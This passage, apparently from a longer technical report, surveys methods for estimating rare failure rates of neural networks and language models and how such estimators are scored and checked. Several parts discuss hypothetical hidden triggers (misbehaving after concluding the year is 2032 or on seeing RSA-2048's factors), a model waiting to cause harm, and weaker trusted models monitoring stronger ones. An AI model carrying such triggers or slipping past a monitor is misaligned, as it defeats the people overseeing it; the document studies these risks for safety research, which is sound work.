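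That last problem is serious for the injury filter. Researchers could fit a distribution to the classifier's activations and lower the classifier's score in stages, but no judge can tell from 512 numbers whether somebody in a story has been hurt. They could train another model to predict harm from the same activations, but if it were accurate on the texts that the classifier misses, Redwood could have used it as the filter instead.

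## Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

Importance sampling and splitting both have to reach failures before they can estimate how common failures are. If a model fails only on inputs that nobody can find, both methods usually return zero. Some researchers therefore try to work out the failure rate from the model's weights, or from its behaviour on inputs where it does not fail. (GA-AMLS already goes part of the way, since it looks for activations that would cause a failure and never for the inputs behind them.)

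### A failure that no search can find

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed number of bits that look random. Computers calculate hashes almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a text that produces a given hash. Suppose a model fails only when the hash of its input begins with 30 zero bits. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the failure rate is $2^{-30}$, or about 1 in a billion. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate this rate without seeing a failure.

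Testers who didn't know the rule would have to run the model about a billion times to find a failure. The methods from earlier sections wouldn't help them, because changing one word changes the whole hash. No word makes a failure more likely, so a proposal distribution can't be weighted towards failures. A random walk that starts from an input whose hash begins with 29 zeros is no more likely to reach a failure than one that starts from any other input.

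Wu and Hilton give a more extreme example, a model that outputs the standard 256-bit hash SHA-256 of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is hopeless, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate at $2^{-256}$.

The number of zero bits affects whether the example represents a practical risk. A 2022 version uses 80, which makes the failure rate about 1 in $10^{24}$. A system producing a trillion outputs a day would take about 3 billion years to reach one expected failure, so a failure this rare matters only if somebody can produce the trigger on purpose. With 30 zero bits, 200 million outputs would have a 17 percent chance of containing a failure.

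In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, Hilton (2025) describes a more natural trigger. A model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model would probably notice inconsistencies and realise the articles were fake. Hilton hopes that examining the model's internals could reveal the branch that leads to the bad behaviour, even if nobody can write a convincing newspaper from 2032.

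The hash calculation assumes that the bits behave like independent coin flips. This is unproven for SHA-256, but nobody has found a reason to doubt it. The methods below make similar assumptions about the numbers inside a language model, where independence is much less plausible.

### Fitting a bell curve to the gap

*Activation extrapolation* means fitting a distribution to a model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimating the probability of a rare event from the tail of that distribution. Wu and Hilton tested two versions on the small transformers described earlier, with the model choosing a particular target token as the rare event.

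Their simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit on each input. The gap is below zero unless the model chooses the target. If the gaps have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and they follow a normal distribution, then the probability of the event is

$$\Pr\left[\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2) \ge 0\right].$$

Suppose the gap averages −20 with a standard deviation of 4. The target then wins only when the gap is more than five standard deviations above its average, which happens for about 1 in 3.5 million inputs if the gap is normally distributed. If the gap instead follows a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, the rate is about 1 in 8,700, or 400 times higher, because that distribution has heavier tails.

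Almost all the gaps in a sample lie within three standard deviations of the average, so they provide little evidence about the shape of the curve at five standard deviations. Hilton reported that when his team modelled the logits as Gaussian, the body of the distribution did not describe its tails well. The team even helped the method by fitting the four adjustable constants in the version it tested to the known answers for other tokens.

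### Recombining the parts of different activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition tries to get more out of the same sample by mixing parts of different activations. Hilton compares it to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle and concluding that red circles and blue triangles are possible too. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activation just before the logits for each.
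2. Rescale and rotate the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model choose the target token, and note its direction.
4. Split each whitened activation into a part $a$ that lies along this direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and calculate the share of combinations for which the model would choose the target:

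$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\left\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ leads to the target}\right\}.$$

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. For each remainder, the values of $a$ that lead to the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the values once and look up how many fall inside instead of checking each combination. The same model runs also work for every target token, whereas importance sampling needs new runs for each one.

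The estimate is unbiased only if $a$ and $b$ are independent. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker property. Suppose a failure requires both $a$ and $b$ to be extreme, and each is extreme on 1 in 10,000 inputs. If they are independent, the failure rate is 1 in 100 million. If the same inputs make both extreme, it could be as high as 1 in 10,000, and if they are never extreme together, it is zero. The correlation can be zero in all three cases because it depends mostly on ordinary inputs.

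In practice the estimates tend to be too high, and Parulekar and Liu found that the overestimation got worse as events became rarer. They point out that a few dimensions of a language model's activations take extreme values, and that this structure can survive whitening. Recombination can then produce activations that no input would produce. Their own method doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the distribution it fits also treats the whitened coordinates as independent. They argue that an explicit distribution is still easier to inspect and replace.

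Recombination also needs both parts to contribute about equally to the event. Wu and Hilton show why with an example in which $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables. The last column applies their formulas to a one-in-a-billion event.

| What leads to the target | Samples needed for probability $p$ | Samples for 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only a large $a$ | $p^{-1}$ | 1 billion |
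| A large $a + 2b$ | $p^{-5/9}$ | 100,000 |
| A large $a + b$ | $p^{-1/2}$ | 32,000 |

If only $a$ affects the output, pairing it with a different $b$ changes nothing, and the method is no better than naive sampling. In the transformers, $a$ has one dimension and $b$ has 511, so $a$ would have almost no influence along most directions. The method therefore looks for a direction that is especially important for the target token.

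An uneven split only makes the estimate noisier, so its effect should disappear as the sample grows. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples, the estimates improved but then levelled off, still worse than those from importance sampling. The remaining error must therefore come mainly from the assumption of independence.

### How the four methods ranked

Importance sampling had the lowest average loss over the eight input distributions, followed by the decomposition and then the Gaussian baseline, as shown in the table. An exact estimate has a loss of 0, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

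| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The Gaussian method barely beat the constant, and it did worse in two of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. The decomposition was the best method in only one combination, Spanish words on the one-layer model. On the four-layer model, it was hardly better than the constant for hexadecimal strings and for capitalised words from Python code.

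Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because developers could use a good version in training. If the estimate is a smooth function of the model's weights, developers can train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find failures and train on them. That stops working when nobody can find any failures, but activation extrapolation would still give developers an estimate to lower.

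### Following a distribution through the network

Both of these methods use only the model's last layer. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, also proposed in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) a method that uses every layer. It treats the model and a detector for catastrophic outputs as one network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Starting from a description of the inputs, the method approximates the distribution of activations after the first layer, uses that to approximate the distribution after the second, and so on. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution gives to 1.

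The simplest version treats each layer's activations as a multivariate normal distribution with the right means and covariances, and ignores everything else about their shape. Neural networks commonly include an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes a normal distribution no longer normal. The approximation therefore becomes inaccurate at the first layer with this operation, and the error carries into later layers.

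A second version treats an activation as a sum of features, such as directions that represent particular concepts, and assumes that their strengths vary independently. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 features are active at once, and each is active for 1 input in 100. The estimated probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-40}$. But if one kind of input activates all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

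Learning the right features is also hard, because the training procedure rewards features that describe typical activations well. A feature for "lethality" might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs, so the procedure may never learn it. The Center says finding a better training objective is one of the main open questions.

The Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. One is that it discards information about how the network calculated each value. For example, a network's first layer might calculate an unpredictable yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might calculate the same function again and check that the answers match. They always do, but a method that tracks only the distribution of the current layer's values treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a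 50% chance that they match. With 30 checks of this kind, each using a different function, it would estimate a probability of about 1 in a billion that all of them match, even though they always do.

The other flaw is that the approximate distribution may include activations that no input could produce. A network that checks its own calculations for consistency will then appear to fail checks that it always passes. If the distribution excludes these activations, it describes the activations from some set of real inputs, and the estimate can be above zero only if that set contains a real failure. The researchers must then search for failures again.

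If a function on $N$ possible inputs is equally likely to return 1 on exactly one input or on none, and nobody can tell which, a reasonable estimate of how often it returns 1 is $1/(2N)$. A method restricted to real inputs can't give that estimate, because it has to report zero until someone finds an input on which the function returns 1.

The Center suggested tracking summary quantities, such as averages of products of activations, without requiring that they come from any actual distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach successfully to a simple kind of network. (Its first author, Wilson Wu, is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) The method tracks *cumulants* from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a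 distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more of them therefore makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

The networks are multilayer perceptrons, which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function, and their inputs are random normal numbers. For a network of width $n$ and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, the researchers prove that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method had a lower error than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases less than a hundredth as large. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

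This is the strongest evidence so far that researchers can estimate how often rare events occur without finding any. But the weights of these networks are random, so there is no learned structure for the method to miss. A trained injury classifier is mostly learned structure, and Hilton expects trained models to be much harder for that reason.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen so far

Extreme value theory takes a different approach, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a flood that happens once in a thousand years from a century of records. It needs no model of how the network works, only a score that shows how close each observation came to disaster. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the part of a distribution above a high threshold $u$ follows roughly the same family of curves under weak conditions. This family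 is the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Far from the threshold, small differences in $\xi$ change the probability a lot. At $y = 10\sigma$, it is 1 in 22,000 if $\xi = 0$, 1 in 1,024 if $\xi = 0.1$, and zero if $\xi = -0.1$, because the tail ends there. Only observations above the threshold help to estimate $\xi$, and with 100 of them the standard error is about 0.1, so the data could easily be compatible with all three values of $\xi$.

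Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to language models. They start with each query's *elicitation probability* $p$, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the bad behaviour. A query can have a small but measurable $p$ even if the model has never misbehaved on it. They convert $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

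and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ is a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

This corresponds to $\xi = 0$. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, where $n$ is the number of deployment queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase does the same, so the exponent is about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst query in 100,000 gets the bad answer 1.7 percent of the time.

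Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, at most 900 times as many. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude when a normal distribution was fitted to all the scores. With their method, the average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

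The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the normal distribution. The method is therefore biased toward overestimates, which are safer than underestimates.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would give one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. To measure broader behaviour, they have to sample many answers to each query and count the bad ones. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million will probably produce no bad answers in 500 attempts, so its estimated score will be minus infinity. Jones and colleagues did test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they needed queries that sometimes produced a bad answer.

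The more basic assumption is that the worst queries in deployment resemble the worst ones in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes an experiment in which this assumption failed. A language model had to keep a password secret, and unusually strong attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the test described the ordinary prompts and gave no information about the strong attacks.

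Forecasts can also be too low for prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

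Error in the forecast can come from three sources. Random variation in the highest test scores usually raises the forecast when the line is fitted in the standard way. A tail that curves away from the line can raise or lower it, and a rare kind of input missing from the test lowers it. A larger test is less likely to miss a rare kind of input, but no formula can recover information about inputs that are absent from the test.

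Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. In the password experiment, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the model also became much less likely to reveal the password. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a run with no safeguard and a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

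A similar extrapolation would be easy to try on the injury filter. The classifier scores every injury in the test set, including those it catches, and a low score shows how close it came to a miss. Suppose 40 of the 2,447 injuries score below 0.1 and 8 score below 0.01. If each further tenfold drop in the threshold also leaves a fifth as many injuries below it, the expected number below 0.0001 is 0.32, a false negative rate of 0.013 percent at that threshold. This needs no new labels, but it assumes that the lowest-scoring injuries are more extreme examples of the ones just above them. A remark about somebody's past life may score 0.001 because the classifier doesn't recognise that kind of death at all, and the number of injuries between 0.01 and 0.1 can't be used to estimate how common such remarks are.

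### Why a mathematical proof would not settle the matter

A proven upper limit on the failure rate would be better than any of these estimates. Formal verification can prove such a limit for some networks, including the small collision-prediction network that Webb and colleagues used to check their splitting method. Computation is an obstacle for large networks. The Alignment Research Center notes that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, which means a fast method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution.

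Even with unlimited computing power, a proof needs a mathematical definition of failure. Researchers can define a collision between two cars mathematically, but no formula covers every sentence in which a reader would say that somebody gets hurt. They can instead define failure by another model's output. Wu and Hilton suggest that a program could count as buggy if GPT-4 labels it buggy when prompted. That definition is precise enough for a proof, but the proof would limit only how often GPT-4 applies the label.

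Suppose somebody proved that at most one output in a million passes the injury filter but is classified as injurious by a reference model. If the reference model detects a tenth of the injuries that the filter misses, the real rate could be as high as 10 in a million. If it detects none of them, the proof puts no limit on the real rate. As with the substitute events used in splitting, only a good sample of the filter's misses could show what fraction the reference model detects.

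The inputs are also hard to define formally. A proof can cover all small changes to an image, or all strings of random tokens, but nobody has a formula for the stories people will ask a system to continue.

The Center acknowledges it doesn't know how to build a reliable detector of catastrophes. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted model examine the stronger model's proposals, with more time to think and the ability to ask questions and run experiments. This fails if the stronger model can cause harm that the weaker one cannot recognise. The Center still expects estimation to be harder, and has prioritised it.

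### Matolcsi's objections and the Center's replies

David Matolcsi spent a year working on these ideas at the Center and later joined the European AI Office. In *Low Probability Estimation*, a post giving his personal views, he explains why he doubts the programme will succeed.

He argues that the model does not contain all the information needed to estimate its failure rate. Suppose researchers discover that a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 1 in 5,000 prompts. All three occur together in about 1 in 125 billion prompts if the properties are independent, but in 1 in 5,000 if they always occur together. The actual rate depends on how often people write prompts that combine these properties, which researchers can't learn from the network's weights.

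According to Matolcsi, the Center replies that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model "knows". If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, that correlation is in its weights and a good method should find it. Matolcsi calls this reasonable but says it rules out useful forecasts of accidental misbehaviour, because a model usually has no information about how often it will go wrong. He adds that he tried hard to understand what "knowing" means here and still cannot explain it.

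The Alignment Research Center's position is stronger for deliberate misbehaviour. A model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm must be able to recognise one, and the Center expects such a model to cause catastrophes at a far higher rate than an honest one. An estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and still distinguish the two. The injury classifier's misses are accidents, though, and Redwood wanted to know whether training had roughly halved their rate, which an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can't show.

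Matolcsi also objects that a model could choose a trigger that testers can't include in any useful distribution. He borrows an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't find them to put in a prompt. They could fill prompts with random primes of the right size, but the chance of including a correct one would be less than 1 in $10^{300}$. Even if testers estimated the failure rate perfectly, it would be too small to affect training.

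Hilton's partial answer to problems of this kind is that testers might not have to write down the inputs if they can describe them, for instance as "texts whose hash begins with a long string of zeros". An estimation method based on reasoning about the model could perhaps use that description directly. In the 2032 example, testers who don't know who will be president could randomise the name and other details, in the hope that the model would treat some combination as real. But they would still have to think of the right kind of trigger. Hilton concedes that researchers may not be able to tell efficiently whether a model has a hidden trigger, and that a method might need advice that points to it. Matolcsi says the Center acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but he knows of no proposed solution.

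His biggest worry is that the methods may not work at all. He points out that the Center's own method did worse than importance sampling in its experiments on language models, and that its mathematical result covered only a toy problem. He contrasts this with what the methods would eventually have to estimate, such as the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words that end in a particular death threat. He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending.

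Hilton agrees that search-based methods are ahead, although the decomposition did beat naive sampling. He is continuing because of a conjecture that the Center calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, then a method that reasons from the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well, perhaps with the help of advice about that structure. The 2026 result on random networks, which came after Matolcsi's post, supports the conjecture in a simple case. But matching naive sampling would not be enough for a failure rate of 1 in a billion, where naive sampling is useless at any normal budget. The advantage on rare events would also have to carry over to trained networks, and the Center has not shown that it does.

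Matolcsi is more hopeful about using the estimates for training. Attackers would look for distributions of inputs on which the estimated risk is high, and developers would train the model to reduce it. This could help even if the estimates were not accurate failure rates, and he thinks experiments with much simpler methods would be worthwhile. But he worries about training against an unreliable estimate. If developers used Quadratic Logit Decomposition this way and the estimate fell a hundredfold, failures might have become 100 times rarer, or the training might have made $a$ and $b$ more dependent, so that the recombined activations no longer included the ones that cause failures.

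## Checking an estimator before trusting it

Developers need an estimator when failures are too rare to count, so they can't check its estimate directly. They can test it on problems where they know the failure rate, then consider how far the results apply to the original problem.

### Events that a large budget can count

Wu and Hilton measured the reference rates for each input distribution with about 4.3 billion model runs, 65,536 times as many as each method could use. They developed the methods on four of the eight input distributions and ran them on the other four only after finalizing the design. The results were similar on both sets. They also set the temperatures for importance sampling using tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which are common enough to measure with a modest number of model runs. A developer can therefore set the temperatures this way without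 reference rates for the rarest events.

The reference rates are also estimated from counts, so they have sampling error. According to Parulekar and Liu, the standard error is about 48 percent for a one-in-a-billion token and 15 percent for one ten times as common. This error hardly matters when an estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, but it can obscure which of two similarly accurate methods is better. With fifty sightings, the standard error falls to 14 percent.

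A test of this size needs a program as the judge, because 4.3 billion human labels would cost $1.4 billion at Redwood's 33 cents a label. A team that relies on human labelers could still test the sampling part of its method, for example by estimating how often the generator writes some rare word, but this would not test the judging.

An estimator that is accurate for events frequent enough to count may not be accurate for rarer ones. Yang and colleagues tested the cut-and-rewrite method of Dorman and colleagues on events whose rates they had calculated. The method was accurate for moderately frequent events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even though it was given 1.38 times as much compute as the competing method.

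The ranking of two methods can also reverse as events get rarer. On the two-layer and four-layer transformers, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) was more accurate than GA-AMLS, the splitting method that works on activations, for tokens more common than about 1 in 2 million. GA-AMLS was more accurate in every rarer group, if overestimates and underestimates count equally. Someone who had only enough compute to count the more common tokens would have picked the wrong method for the rarer ones.

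The test events may also not resemble real failures. A single token is easy to check for, but it is not much like a sentence that implies a death. Yang and colleagues regard constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable as a research topic of its own.

### Loosening the threshold

A developer can stay closer to the real failure by loosening its definition until it is common enough to measure with naive sampling. Yang and colleagues' profanity test allows this because it counts a failure whenever a classifier score is above a cutoff, so lowering the cutoff makes failures more common. The judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also gives graded scores, so researchers could count answers that score at least 0.5 instead of at least 0.75.

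In this invented example, the injury filter's labelled test set already gives the number of misses at every threshold. The team would run the estimator at several thresholds, scale its estimates to the size of the test set, and compare them with those counts.

| Threshold | Misses counted | Exact 95% interval | Misses estimated | Estimate divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 81 to 122 | 110 | 1.10 |
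| Medium | 30 | 20 to 43 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Fairly strict | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 6 | 0.60 |

Each estimate lies inside the interval for its count, so the two agree. But the ratio of estimate to count falls steadily, and if it kept falling at the same pace, the estimate would be less than half the true number at the threshold where only two misses remain. The counts are too small to show whether the trend is real, but its possibility is a good reason to look at the ratios over the whole range as well as separately.

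Like a comparison of classifiers at loose thresholds, this test can't reveal a kind of failure that appears only at the strict end.

### Planting failures

The team could also build a weakness into the filter. For example, the team could make the filter accept every continuation that contains the word "lantern", whatever its score. If the word appears in 1 of 800 continuations, and 2.4 percent of the continuations with the word contain an injury, the planted failure rate is 3 in 100,000 unfiltered continuations.

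The team can measure that rate cheaply because a program can find the word. About 5,000 of 4 million continuations contain it, and people label only those. They should find about 120 injuries, which gives the rate to within about 9 percent for $1,650. Labelling random continuations until they found as many would cost about $1.3 million. Someone who doesn't know about the lanterns then runs the estimator on the filter with and without the weakness. The estimate should be about 3 in 100,000 higher with the weakness.

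Methods that read the classifier's activations need to be tested with a weakness planted inside the network, because a rule added outside it doesn't change the activations. The team would have to train the weakness into the classifier and then check by sampling that the training had worked.

Webb and colleagues could check their estimator against known failures without planting any, because formal verification had already identified the 172 properties their collision network could violate. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, a few unusually strong attacks revealed the flaws in a forecast that had looked fine on ordinary prompts.

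A missed planted failure is more informative than a found one because it proves that the method has a blind spot. Finding ten out of ten shows only that the method finds the kinds of failure someone thought to plant. A weakness triggered by a word is very regular, unlike one triggered by a remark about a past life. Planted failures that imply harm without naming it would make a harder and fairer test, though people would have to do more of the labelling.

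### Why agreement between runs proves little

An estimator can give similar answers on every run and still be wrong, so agreement between runs is not enough reason to trust it. Parulekar and Liu repeated their estimates five times for each of 264 combinations of token, model and input distribution. Repeated GA-AMLS estimates typically differed by about 25 percent or less, but the errors varied far more from token to token, with a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2 percent of the total variance because the method made nearly the same error each time.

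The usual diagnostics for random walks did not reveal this either. The acceptance rate was close to the intended 57 percent, even in runs whose estimates were far too low. The particles' scores also became nearly unrelated to their earlier values within tens of the 900 steps at each level.

Changing an assumption was more revealing. GA-AMLS assumes a particular thickness for the tails of the activation distribution. The researchers varied this thickness for 12 tokens on each of three input distributions. For hexadecimal strings, the number of the 12 estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low was zero with the heaviest tails, one with the default, six with thinner tails and eleven with a normal distribution. Results for the other two input distributions barely changed. A developer can run this check on the real problem without knowing the true rate. If the estimate changes by a factor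 of 1,000 when the tails change, it depends mostly on an assumption that the developer can't check from the sample. A stable estimate may still be wrong for some other reason.

### Scoring errors that span many orders of magnitude

To compare methods on known rates, researchers have to combine hundreds of errors into one score. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because the score would depend almost entirely on the most common events. If an event has a true rate of 1 in 100,000 and the estimate is 10 percent too high, the squared error is $10^{-12}$. For a one-in-a-billion event, an estimate 1,000 times too high has almost the same squared error, and an estimate of zero has a squared error of only $10^{-18}$.

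Dividing the error by the true rate before squaring it gives the relative squared error, $(\hat\mu/\mu - 1)^2$, where $\mu$ is the true rate and $\hat\mu$ the estimate. This treats rare and common events alike, but the result is never more than 1 for an underestimate, while it is 81 for an estimate ten times too high. A program that always prints zero would therefore do well. For an event with a rate of 1 in 10 billion, naive sampling with 64,000 draws has an expected relative squared error of about 156,000, so always printing zero would count as a 156,000-fold improvement. Yang and colleagues saw this problem with the token "TheNitrome", which has about that rate. Their estimates for it were the worst of the tokens they plotted, mostly far too low, yet it showed the largest improvement over naive sampling.

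Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

$$D = \frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1.$$

Underestimates cost more than overestimates, and the gap widens as the error grows.

The Shifted-Power Bregman loss of Parulekar and Liu makes that gap adjustable:

$$B = \mu^{\alpha-2-\gamma}\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu}\frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

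The integral adds up a penalty from the true rate to the estimate. The penalty depends on the distance from the true rate and is weighted more heavily near zero. A larger $\alpha$ makes this weighting steeper. The factor in front makes events of different rarity count about equally when $\gamma = 0$, while a positive $\gamma$ gives the rarest events extra weight. The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

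With $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0$, setting $\alpha = 2$ gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting $\alpha = 1.5$ makes the loss symmetric, so an estimate wrong by a factor $m$ in either direction costs

$$2\left(\sqrt m + \frac{1}{\sqrt m} - 2\right).$$

Here are the three losses for a true rate of 1 in 10 million. The last column uses $\varepsilon = 3.5\times10^{-12}$, the value the researchers chose for $\alpha = 1.5$.

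| Estimate | Relative squared error | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-Power, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too high | 998,001 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too low | 0.998 | 992 | 58 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | 334 |

Squared error on a logarithmic scale would be simpler, and Wu and Hilton got much the same results with it. They object that it isn't a *proper* scoring rule, meaning one where the best strategy is to report the rate you expect. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million. Reporting the average, about 1 in 2 million, gives the right expected number of failures and the lowest expected Itakura–Saito loss. Expected squared log error is lowest at 1 in 10 million, which understates the expected number of failures fivefold.

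Parulekar and Liu also describe their loss as proper. The integral is proper, but the factor in front of it depends on the true rate, which isn't available to the estimator. With $\alpha = 1.5$, this factor moves the best answer in this example back to 1 in 10 million.

For each event, Yang and colleagues repeat the estimate many times, measure how many powers of ten separate each result from the truth, and take the 95th percentile of these errors as the event's score. They average across events but not across repeated estimates. A score of 1 means that 95 percent of the event's estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong, so a method that returns zero more than 5 percent of the time fails. The score is easy to interpret, but it leaves out the worst 5 percent of runs.

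### What to do with an estimate of zero

Importance sampling often returned exactly zero in the transformer tests, which would have made its average Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate $x$ from most of their methods with $ax^c + b$ before scoring it, where the constant $b$ turns each zero into a small positive number. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss, leaving out the token being scored.

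Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the curve requires the true rates, which a developer doesn't have. Their own loss also uses the true rates, but only to score the estimates, not to change them. Their objection is arithmetically correct. If a method's estimates were all exactly 100 times too high, the fit would set $a$ to 0.01 and the method would get a perfect score.

The fit decided the ranking. With it, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD on average. On the raw estimates, QLD beats both of them on all three models, under either penalty in the next table. On the one-layer model with $\alpha = 2$, QLD has an average loss of 7.9 and ITGIS, the better of the two importance-sampling methods there, has 83,800. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved its results, but a gap of that size comes mainly from the zeros.)

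The figure of 83,800 means little by itself, because the loss for an estimate of zero depends on $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 2$ and the researchers' choice of $\varepsilon$, estimating zero for a one-in-10-million event gives a loss of about 303,000. A tenfold larger $\varepsilon$ would reduce that to about 30,000. The researchers varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude and found that the same method performed best at almost every value, although the losses for importance sampling changed a lot.

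### The best method depends on the cost of underestimating

The contest between QLD and GA-AMLS turns on the penalty. These are the average losses over the eight input distributions.

| Penalty | Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ($\alpha = 1.5$) | QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| | GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| Underestimates cost more ($\alpha = 2$) | QLD | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
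| | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Under the symmetric penalty, GA-AMLS scores clearly better than QLD on two models and about the same on the third. When underestimates are penalized more than overestimates, QLD scores better on all three, because its errors are mostly overestimates. QLD is less accurate for rare tokens, but GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long per token.

Some of these averages depend heavily on a few bad cases. Hexadecimal strings account for more than nine-tenths of GA-AMLS's loss of 20,500, and they are also the main reason for the tie on the two-layer model, where GA-AMLS did better on six of the eight distributions. The symmetric result also depends on which tokens are included. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the noisiest reference rates, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. Even the best score under the symmetric penalty, 17.3, is what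 a method would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110.

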